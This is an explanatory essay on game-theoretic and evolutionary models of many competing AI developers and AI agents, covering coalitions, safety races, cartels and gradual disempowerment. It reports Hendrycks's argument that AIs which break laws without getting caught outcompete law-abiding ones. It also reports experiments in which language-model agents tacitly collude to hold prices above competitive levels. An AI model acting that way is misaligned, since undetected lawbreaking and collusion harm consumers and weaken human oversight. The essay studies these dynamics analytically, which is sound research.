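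Coalitions waste some of their strength because members distrust one another and each would prefer the others to take the risks. In this example, the three allies need to use at least two-thirds of their combined capacity. No coalition can work against a power with more than half the total capacity, unless defence is much easier than attack.

That makes it important to know whether the actors are companies or countries. OpenAI used more computing power than any other leading developer at the end of 2025, but the next four combined could easily exceed its total. If the United States acted as one power, however, it would have three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and the rest of the world combined could not match it.

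A coalition also has to form in time. If the leader's strength relative to its rivals doubles every T months, it outweighs all of them together after

T × log₂(rivals' combined strength / leader's strength)

For a leader with 40% against 60%, this is about 0.58T.

| Leader's relative strength doubles every | Time until it outweighs all three rivals | Time if the allies use 80% of their strength |
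|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 weeks | 8 days | 4 days |

Rivals that need six months to notice the danger, agree on a plan and act will be too late if the leader's relative strength doubles in less than about ten months. They have less time if the leader progresses in secret, and more if they have agreed on an alliance in advance.

If every power grows at the same constant rate, however fast, the leader's advantage over its rivals stays proportionally the same, so they can delay forming a coalition without weakening their position. A coalition is at risk if doublings speed up, or if the leader's head start is already worth several doublings. If four rivals each have as many chips as the leader, a head start of two doublings in software efficiency lets the leader match all four combined. A three-month lead would be worth two doublings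 if capability doubled about every six weeks.

### What happens when people play it out

Simulation games can include alliances, spying and bluffing at once. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves together, often by rolling dice.

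The game's technology tree leads through several levels to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. More than one team often reached it on the final turn, which the facilitators sum up as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Each team then rolled separately for the safety of its own system, and one failed roll was enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each had an independent 80% chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51% of the time.

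This is weak evidence that real developers would arrive together. A turn lasts two years, so teams that finish in the same turn could be more than a year apart, which might be a decisive lead. The facilitators also sometimes announced a breakthrough that every team could use.

The evidence on behaviour is more useful but also limited. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and give few exact counts. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and most of the in-person games took place in Britain.

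In the games, the four teams often formed two blocs. China and its company behaved almost as a single actor, while American companies sometimes cooperated with their government but more often deceived it. In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as MAIM would predict. But the expectation of such attacks evidently didn't stop leaders from racing in those games. Secret build-ups of cyber power could be more destabilising than military build-ups, which rivals could see.

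In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main motive for Chinese action against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and defections were common. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy its system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. The rules may partly explain this, because rivals cannot reward restraint or punish cheating after the last turn. Even a game that began like Fudenberg and Koh's continuing contest therefore ended like the single race in the 2013 model.

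## How is a very large population of AIs modelled?

The teams in Intelligence Rising could bluff and retaliate because each knew who the others were. Ten million AIs with ten million owners couldn't keep track of one another's plans, so population models leave plans out. Evolutionary models describe how the share of each type of AI changes as some types multiply faster than others. Economic models describe what an AI can earn when anyone can add another to the market.

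### Shares and growth rates

The basic evolutionary model is the replicator equation. If type i has share xᵢ and growth rate fᵢ, and the population as a whole grows at the average rate f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly.

Small differences in growth add up. Suppose one type starts at 1% of the population and grows 12% per period, while all its rivals grow 10%. The ratio between the type and its rivals starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%, each period. The type reaches half the population when

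(1.12/1.10)^t = 99

which takes about 255 periods. That is 21 years if a period is a month and just over eight months if it is a day.

The rivals never stop growing. At 10% per period, they would grow about 36-billion-fold while their share fell from 99% to half. No real population has room to grow that much, but a type can lose share for a long time while becoming more numerous and richer.

Selection doesn't always eliminate the losing type either, because copying errors can keep producing it. Suppose 0.1% of the new AIs of a well-behaved type turn out faulty each period, and faulty AIs multiply 2% more slowly. The faulty share of the population then settles at 0.1%/2% = 5%, where errors add faulty AIs as fast as selection removes them.

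### When success breeds opposition

The 12% type wins because its advantage stays the same however common it becomes. Under frequency dependence, a type's growth rate changes with its share of the population. For example, hackers have the most to gain from studying the most widely used AI model, since one exploit then works on many targets. Suppose such attacks cut the 12% type's growth rate by 5 percentage points times its share. Once it has 40% of the population, it grows at 10%, the same rate as the other type. It grows faster than the other type below that share and more slowly above it, so the two coexist.

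Stable coexistence can still be wasteful. Suppose pairs of AIs meet over a resource worth 4. Two peaceful AIs split it, and an aggressive AI takes all of it from a peaceful one. Two aggressive AIs fight, and each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10. Aggressive AIs do better than peaceful ones while aggression is rare, but the two types do equally well once 40% are aggressive. At that point the average AI gets 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 if all were peaceful.

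Frequency dependence can also favour whatever is already common. If AIs work better with others that use the same protocol, the most common protocol keeps gaining users until the whole population uses it.

In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge called frequency-dependent selection more or less the "continuum limit of coalition politics", meaning what coalition politics becomes as the number of actors grows without limit. The two are similar in that A's size gave B and C a reason to combine against it in the example of four AI powers, and a model's popularity attracts attackers in the hacking example.

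But adding actors doesn't by itself turn coalition politics into the spread of counter-strategies. B and C acted because they foresaw what A would do next, while a counter-strategy spreads only after its target is common enough to make it worthwhile. It also has to benefit the individual who uses it, as hacking does, whereas most of the benefit of containing a dominant power goes to others. Suppose each member of a coalition gives up 1 to produce benefits worth 100, shared equally by the whole population. A member gets back 10 in a population of ten but only 0.0001 in a population of a million, where no coalition forms unless somebody rewards members or punishes the rest.

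A type is also different from a power because separately owned copies of a popular model need not share a plan. Millidge's comparison is a useful reminder that large populations can have checks on size, but whether a particular population has them depends on who benefits from opposing the leader.

### Free entry and subsistence income

A market has free entry when anybody can start selling in it. If an AI worker earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by running another copy. Each extra copy lowers earnings a little, and copying stops being profitable once earnings fall to the running cost.

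Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applied this to "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains. Hanson explained to Gizmodo that an em's wage must cover its hardware, its share of the cost of training and whatever premium it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Per hour, that is

w = h + T/n + m

where h is the cost of hardware, T the cost of training, n the total hours that all the trained copies will work and m the premium. Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour and training a specialist costs $10 million. If a million copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds one cent to the hourly wage. A person whose education cost $200,000 and who works 50,000 hours has to recover $4 an hour.

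The most skilled ems earn little more than others, because they are just as easy to copy. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware once people have scanned 1,000 brains and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust them. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Ems on subsistence wages would work most of the time, but they need not suffer hunger or pain.

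In a passage from the book quoted on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

Hanson's world could have billions of ems but only about a thousand major actors. He expects most wages to go to 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Clans borrow, negotiate and take part in politics as units, and shifting coalitions of them may dominate the politics of cities and firms.

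Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which now looks unlikely. The wage argument still holds without this assumption, since it applies to any minds that are cheap to copy. But it also requires free entry, because a company that owns the only copy of a model can charge far more than the running cost. Open-weight models recently trailed the best public ones by about four months, so a developer may be able to charge a premium for a new capability for about that long, or longer if it keeps better models in reserve.

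People who compete with AIs for the same work would earn what the AIs earn. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* sets out the argument with a standard production function,

Y = A·L^a·K^b

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts wages to about 6% of their old level if capital stays the same. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and a doubling of A would restore them. They wouldn't fall at all if a and b added up to 1. The prediction therefore depends on how far AI labour outruns capital, and on whether things that nobody can copy, such as land, hold back output.

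In a conversation reported on Econlib, Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that machines would earn only enough to subsist, while the much smaller number of humans might live well above subsistence. Both expect human wages to fall too, so people would have to live on property or transfers.

### An AI race among a hundred developers

Evolutionary models can also describe how developers behave. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate 100 developers who race against one another in pairs. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Every so often, a developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

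1/(1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own)))

Here f is a payoff and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0 it is a coin toss.

When the race is short, the final prize matters much more than income along the way. If a safe developer tied with another safe developer earns 1 per round, the average payoffs are roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1 | 0 |
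| Unsafe developer earns | 2(1 − p)s | (1 − p)s |

All the developers would be better off safe than unsafe if 1 is greater than (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s

But imitation favours whichever strategy does better against an even mix of the two. Safety wins that comparison only if 1 + 0 is greater than 3(1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off. Above 78%, safe development spreads. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range.

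The same payoffs can produce two equilibria in a game between two developers who reason about each other. Mutual recklessness is always a Nash equilibrium, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets nothing. Mutual safety is also an equilibrium if p is above 67%, and game theory alone can't then determine which of the two to expect. In the population model, imitation determines the outcome, leading to recklessness for p up to 78% and to safety above that.

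Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone grows with the number of teams in each race, because one reckless team is enough to beat all the safe ones. Extending the calculation above to five teams raises the upper threshold from 78% to about 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more and safe behaviour usually spreads. In one of the paper's settings, two developers split a market worth 4 each round and precautions cost 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each. Two unsafe developers who escape detection earn 2(1 − p) each, which is more if p is below 50%. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when risks are low. That advice is hard to apply to dangerous AI, because the model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. One variant spreads the damage from a disaster among the racers,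 but it still doesn't count harm to anyone else.

The model is best suited to an industry with many developers, many races and visible results. But five companies do most of the frontier work, and chance matters more in small populations. In a population of Z developers, a strategy that is no better than the others spreads from one developer to everyone with probability 1/Z, which is 1% for 100 developers and 20% for five. A race to decisive advantage might also happen only once, leaving nobody to imitate the winner. The model also assumes that any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes this assumption by giving the population a structure.

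Laboratory races offer some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fitted an evolutionary model to its players' choices, which reproduced the drop in unsafe play at the highest risk. The benchmark in *Humans Are More Diverse* adds a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent. It predicts that the most common players will be those who are always unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, those who use the added strategy at 60%, and those who start safe and then copy at 90%. These predictions are about the average player in a simple game, so they are a poor guide to what a particular company would do.

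### Does competition wear values away?

If competition can make developers take reckless risks against their own interests, it might also destroy whatever values their AIs start with. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they care about. Once one does so, the others have to follow or lose, and everyone ends up in the same relative position but worse off. Spare resources, physical constraints and coordination limit these traps, but Alexander argues that technology will weaken all three.

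The replicator equation shows how this could happen to friendly AIs. Suppose unfriendly AIs reinvest everything and grow 10% per period, while friendly AIs spend a tenth of their surplus on helping people and grow 9%. The ratio of friendly to unfriendly AIs then halves every 76 periods. After 760 periods it is about a thousandth of what it was at the start, even if no friendly AI becomes unfriendly.

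*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will apply to AIs because they vary, pass on traits to their successors and differ in how well they spread. Hendrycks compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will do better whenever it can profit from breaking the law without getting caught. Companies that insist on the first kind lose business to those that don't. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

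*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. An AI that helps researchers build more intelligent but less interpretable systems counts as selfish, because people lose some control. This definition makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach, but the conclusion then implies less about what such AIs would want.

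The speed at which AI generations pass also matters. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions could pass within a human lifetime, but if training a successor takes three to six months, as it commonly does now, only 160 to 320 would pass in 80 years. People can change an AI's instructions much faster, but they choose which changes to keep, as farmers choose which animals to breed. This selection favours what buyers want, which might be honesty or flattery.

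In the December 2025 talk, Millidge questions whether harsh competition destroys values. Plankton live near the limit of their resources in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they have evolved into many species instead of one perfect competitor. Millidge attributes this to diminishing returns, limited energy budgets that force organisms to specialise, and the new niches each species creates for others. Human kindness and loyalty also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't. On this view, spare resources protect values less than Alexander thinks, because values mostly drift without competitive pressure.

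Diversity among plankton is weak evidence that values would survive, because plankton have no values. The argument about cooperation is stronger, though Millidge expects cooperation only under certain conditions.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | One AI could outgrow all the others combined |
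| Gains from working together | Trade pays better than fighting | AIs with a single goal, such as making paper clips, have less to trade |
| Ways to stop cheating | Cooperators don't get exploited | Reading one another's minds could make cheating almost impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs could remember every past dealing |
| Good communication | Partners can make agreements | AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
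| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | AIs could calculate each time whether betrayal pays |

The condition about reputation can be made exact. Suppose helping costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and AIs help everyone except known cheats. A cooperator receives b and pays c. A cheat pays nothing but is recognised with probability q, so it receives (1 − q)b. Cooperation does better if

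q > c/b

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 4 to the recipient, cheats fail once q, the fraction of the time that others recognise them, exceeds a quarter. Among a billion strangers, q would be close to zero without shared records but could be close to 1 with the records that Millidge imagines.

This supports cooperation among AIs more than cooperation with people. People would fail Millidge's first condition if AIs became much more powerful, and an AI gains little from a good reputation among people who have nothing to offer it. Humans cooperate with one another on a very large scale and still treat most other animals badly. Millidge partly recognises the problem, and his proposals include aligning as many AIs as possible, so that these can band together against the rest, and connecting human brains directly to the AI society.

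Millidge has also described the erosion argument sympathetically elsewhere, so the disagreement is about which force is stronger. In the model of friendly AIs, that depends on whether helping people brings in enough business, protection or goodwill to make up for the resources it uses. If it does, friendly AIs grow as fast as the others.

*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises a reply to Alexander by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who points out that life is fairly good and that the worst Malthusian scenarios haven't come about. This is evidence about competition among people, but it may not apply to a world in which the competitors no longer need people.

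### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build their argument on that difference. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. If AIs replace people in most roles, these systems will no longer need people, and voting and consumer choice will have less influence over them. People could then permanently lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power.

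About 60% of US output currently pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If the money now paid in wages goes to machines instead, companies have less reason to produce what people want. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even easier to replace.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues say this helped spread public education and political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Cultures have depended on people too. An ideology that killed its followers would eventually die out, unless AIs could spread it.

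They cite "Sydney", the volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early case of a cultural pattern that machines help to preserve. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the harm was small.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, like the type that grew at 10% while its rival grew at 12%. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. The paper argues that people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because the systems affect one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits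 on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs.

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that losing wages doesn't mean losing income, because people, or at least some of them, own the capital, and AIs can invest it for them. If copying drives AI wages down to subsistence, as Hanson expects, AIs will have little left to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that this could leave wealth and power in very few hands, but sees no reason why those few people would also lose control if their AIs are aligned.

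The objection is strong if only people own property, but weaker if some capital is used for an AI's own purposes. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and people spend 30% of the return, so their wealth grows 7% a year. A fund that reinvested all its returns would go from 1% of all wealth to half in about 166 years. If capital earned 100% a year, this would take about 28 years. A 30% tax on the fund's returns would keep its share of wealth from growing. Davidson also doubts that competition would push anyone to give AIs property, since a person can let AIs run a business without supervision and still own the proceeds.

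On politics, Davidson asks how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would lose power against their will. They could ask truthful AIs to warn them, and they are few enough to negotiate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson says this guess comes from a couple of days' thought. It also assumes that a few people stay in charge, so it applies less to a world where power is fully diluted.

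Davidson's best case for the paper assumes more competitors, with about 20 frontier developers, several rival blocs and hundreds of companies that adapt AI models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own. Companies that tolerate this have an advantage over those that don't, and people adopt beliefs that justify what is profitable. Those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than expected. Even so, mild misalignment might not last, because millions of superintelligent AIs could be working on alignment in the meantime.

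The follow-up essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* restates the central claim: institutions serve people mostly because people are useful to them. Davidson's reply is partly compatible with this, because most people could lose their influence even if a few owners kept theirs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper from the opposite direction, for underestimating how people would react. In the paper's account, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička expects movements against AI, countermovements, and countries that adopt it at very different speeds. In a population model, such resistance would be another form of frequency dependence, because AIs' growing share would provoke restrictions that slow their growth.

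Jedlička identifies a force missing from the model but does not estimate its size. If the rest of the economy grew at 10%, a backlash that cut the growth of AI-run firms from 12% to 11% would roughly double the time they took to reach half the economy. A backlash that cut their growth below 10% would make their share shrink. People might also react before AIs have displaced many of them, just as a rumour can cause a run on a solvent bank. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity, and argues that the most serious upheavals may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

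## How many actors are few enough to bargain and collude?

Four AI powers can form an alliance against the strongest of them, but in a population of a million, almost nobody gains enough from an alliance to join one. Cooperation must become harder somewhere between those numbers. Economists have looked for the dividing line by studying cartels, whose members agree to sell less so that prices rise. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, but AI powers would face a similar problem, because an agreement to hold back often benefits those who stay outside it.

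### The Cournot model

The three sellers in the price war chose prices, but firms in the Cournot model (1838) choose quantities, and their total output determines the price. AI developers would fit the model if each decided how much computing capacity to build and then sold the output for whatever the market would pay.

If we choose units so that the profit on each unit sold is 1 − X, where X is the firms' total output, a firm that produces x earns x(1 − X). If the other firms produce Y between them, its best choice is (1 − Y)/2. In the Nash equilibrium all n firms do this at once, so each produces 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)². *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that total output in this equilibrium typically lies between the monopoly and perfectly competitive levels.

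A cartel of all n firms would produce the monopoly output of 1/2 and earn 1/4, or 1/(4n) per member. Two firms would earn 0.125 each instead of 0.111, a gain of 12.5%. Ten firms would triple their profits, from 0.008 each to 0.025. Larger groups therefore gain more from a cartel, but each firm also gains more by staying out while the others form one.

### Selten's dividing line

In 1973 the economist Reinhard Selten used this model to derive a dividing line between few and many competitors, in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*.

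Selten's game has three stages. First, every firm decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing the others' decisions. Each participant then proposes a list of production quotas for a group of participants, and the list binds that group if all its members propose the same one. Finally, all the firms learn the outcome and choose how much to produce, but cartel members cannot exceed their quotas.

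Suppose every firm but one joins the cartel. The cartel's best total quota is still 1/2. The outsider produces half of what remains, which is 1/4, so the profit per unit falls to 1/4 and the outsider earns 1/16. If it had joined, it would have earned 1/(4n), which is the same amount when n is 4. With five firms, a firm earns 1/20 by joining and 1/16 by staying out, so a cartel of all five can't be an equilibrium.

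When there are more than four firms, each firm in Selten's solution joins the talks with the same probability, chosen so that joining and staying out yield the same average profit. A worthwhile cartel forms if fewer than (n − 1)/2 of the n firms stay out.

| Firms | Profit each in a full cartel | Profit each with no cartel | Chance that a firm joins the talks | Chance of a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
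| 2 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 53% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 11% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 8% | Below 0.01% |

These probabilities depend on treating all firms alike. If four of the five firms joined a cartel and the fifth stayed out, each member would earn 0.031 and the outsider 0.063. Both amounts exceed the 0.030 a firm expects under Selten's solution, and no firm could then gain by joining or leaving the cartel. But all five would rather be the outsider. Firms that could settle who stays out would collude more often than the table suggests, though large groups would gain little by doing so. With ten firms, the only stable partial cartel has six members, who each earn less than 1% more than they would with no cartel.

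The result also assumes that the other firms would form a cartel without the outsider. If four firms could commit to abandoning the cartel unless the fifth joined, the fifth would earn 1/36 instead of 1/16 by staying out, so it would join. A treaty that takes effect only when every party has signed relies on the same threat.

Selten expected most markets to have a fairly sharp line between few and many, but cautioned that its position would depend on costs and demand. A small change to the model shows by how much. If the profit per unit is (1 − X)^b instead of 1 − X, the same calculation allows a full cartel of up to

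(1 + 1/b)^(1 + b)

firms. The limit is four when b is 1, as in Selten's model. It falls to three when b is 2 and rises to seven when b is ¼, in which case the price stays high until the market is nearly full.

It would therefore be a mistake to infer much from AI having five leading developers, which puts it right on Selten's line between few and many. A pact among them to slow down would also differ from a cartel in that a developer that stayed out, though it could take customers from the members, would share the harm if its haste caused a disaster.

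### Laboratory markets

In the best-known laboratory tests, participants play firms and choose outputs over many rounds for real money. They can't talk or sign contracts, so any collusion has to be tacit, meaning it arises without an explicit agreement.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and reported new ones with two, three, four and five firms under a common design. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three tended to produce the Nash output. Groups of four or five never colluded. They typically produced the Nash output or more, and some came close to perfect competition. Without contracts, the limit for collusion was therefore two or three firms, lower than Selten's.

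More time helps small groups collude. Daniel Friedman and colleagues let participants play 1,200 periods and found that pairs and groups of three were highly competitive at first but slowly became more collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, tested whether groups of four would do the same. They ran six markets with two firms and six with four. Each period lasted four seconds, and participants saw everyone's output and profit from the previous period but didn't know the formula relating output to profit.

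| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of a full cartel | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total output in the Nash equilibrium | 66 | 79.2 |
| Average total output, last 400 periods | 58.6 | 89.0 |
| Markets that sustained the cartel output | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

One group of four came close to the cartel output around period 800 but later returned to the Nash level. Output in the four-firm markets fell for about 600 periods and then stopped falling, so an even longer experiment might not have changed the result.

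Small groups seem to need repeated contact to collude. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, studied a market in which theory predicts that four sellers will charge higher prices than two if they meet only once. Prices followed that prediction when participants faced randomly chosen rivals. When participants kept the same rivals, pairs charged substantially more than with random rivals, while groups of four charged about the same. The predicted difference disappeared, and towards the end pairs charged more than groups of four.

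These experiments don't settle whether the number of firms itself matters, because adding a firm to a Cournot market also changes everyone's payoffs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the two effects. They measured the incentive to collude as F, a firm's gain from collusion divided by its further gain from cheating on the others. In their standard markets, F was 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four, and pairs colluded more, as usual. When they adjusted the payoffs so that F was 0.64 for two, three and four firms, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit.

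That result covers only small groups playing 20 rounds, so coordination could still be harder in a group of fifty. But it suggests that the familiar contrast between two and four firms is due more to incentives than to the difficulty of coordinating.

### How patience and monitoring move the line

The ratio F also determines how patient firms must be to sustain a cartel without contracts. Suppose n firms play the Cournot game repeatedly with no known end, each sees what the others produce, and everyone returns to the Nash output forever if anyone cheats. The discount factor δ measures their patience, with a profit next period worth δ times the same profit now.

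A firm that keeps to the cartel earns 1/(4n) every period. If the others keep to it, the best way to cheat is to produce (n + 1)/(4n), which earns (n + 1)²/(16n²) for one period, as *OPEC as a cartel* works out. After that, the cheat earns only the Nash profit. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

1/(4n) ≥ (1 − δ)·(n + 1)²/(16n²) + δ/(n + 1)²

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

The threshold equals 1/(1 + F), which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.61 for four, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. It rises because each firm in a larger group gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and has more to gain from cheating (Escrihuela-Villar, 2026, *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*).

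Any number of firms can meet this condition if they are patient enough. A period here is the time the other firms take to notice cheating and respond, so faster monitoring has the same effect as more patience. The table assumes that every firm discounts future profits at 10% a year.

| Time to notice and respond | Discount factor per period | Largest group that can collude |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 37 |
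| One month | 0.992 | 499 |
| One day | 0.9997 | About 15,300 |

AIs that checked one another's output every day could in theory sustain a cartel of thousands, far above Selten's threshold. The results differ because in Selten's game the other firms can keep colluding when one stays out, whereas in the repeated game a single firm that breaks away ends the cartel for everyone.

That threat may not be believable in a large group. After one firm in a hundred cheats, the other 99 are supposed to stop colluding forever. If they could instead enforce a cartel among themselves, each would earn about 13 times the Nash profit. The cheat would then be in the position of Selten's outsider and earn about 50 times as much as each cartel member.

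Perfect monitoring is also much harder with many firms. If one of two cartel members doubles its output, profit per unit falls by half, but if one of a hundred does, profit per unit falls by 1%, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. Members of the larger cartel would have to inspect one another's production directly, because they could learn very little from the market price.

On the other hand, the formula exaggerates the temptation to cheat in a large group. With a hundred firms, it allows a single firm to raise its output about fifty-fold overnight, which an AI developer couldn't do without far more chips. If a firm could at most double its output, the threshold for a hundred firms would be about 0.50 instead of 0.96, and it would stay below 0.59 for any number of firms.

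Small numbers don't guarantee collusion either. Escrihuela-Villar calculates how patient two firms must be to collude when their products differ. In one version of the model, the threshold is 0.57 when the products are poor substitutes and 0.99 when they are nearly identical. The second threshold is higher than the one for a hundred firms in the basic Cournot game.

It is also unclear whether people collude less when they are less patient, as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* varied the discount rate and the number of firms (two, three or four) in laboratory markets. Markets with more firms had higher output and lower prices, but higher discount rates did not reduce collusion further.

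### Collusion among AI agents

Researchers have started to run similar experiments with language models in place of people. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers. Each seller was a copy of the same small open-weight model from DeepSeek, instructed to value long-run profit. The researchers ran each market size ten times. In each run, the sellers set prices for up to 1,000 rounds without communicating.

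| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds before stable collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | Never within 1,000 |

Adding a third seller raised prices, but collusion weakened with four and failed with five. This is close to Selten's threshold, but probably by coincidence, because these sellers set prices instead of quantities and had no binding agreements.

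Five firms did collude in another experiment. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 agents chose output and investment for 300 periods. In nine runs with two equal firms, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the Nash level. In three runs with five firms, whose market shares started at 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level.

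The smallest of the five firms acted much like Selten's outsider. While the other four held back production, it produced more than its Nash output and earned over twice its Nash profit. It was too small to lower the price much by itself. But high prices depended on the large firms' restraint. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period, prices fell almost to the Nash level.

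The choice of model can matter as much as the number of firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) kept the number of firms at four and varied which models ran them, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. On a scale where 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the profit of a full cartel, four copies of Claude scored 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT gained nothing from collusion, because their prices drifted above the level that would maximize a cartel's profit and never settled. These were the companies' cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, so the ranking may not hold for their strongest ones.

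Lee found no significant difference in collusion between same-model and mixed markets overall, even though copies of a single model might be expected to collude more easily because each could predict the others' choices from its own. Markets with one copy of each model were, however, less collusive than the average same-model market. The high correlation between models' errors is therefore a poor guide to whether they will collude.

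The mixed markets also had free riders. Gemini tended to set the highest price, and the other models' prices settled a few cents below it. As a result, Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek from the high prices it had helped establish.

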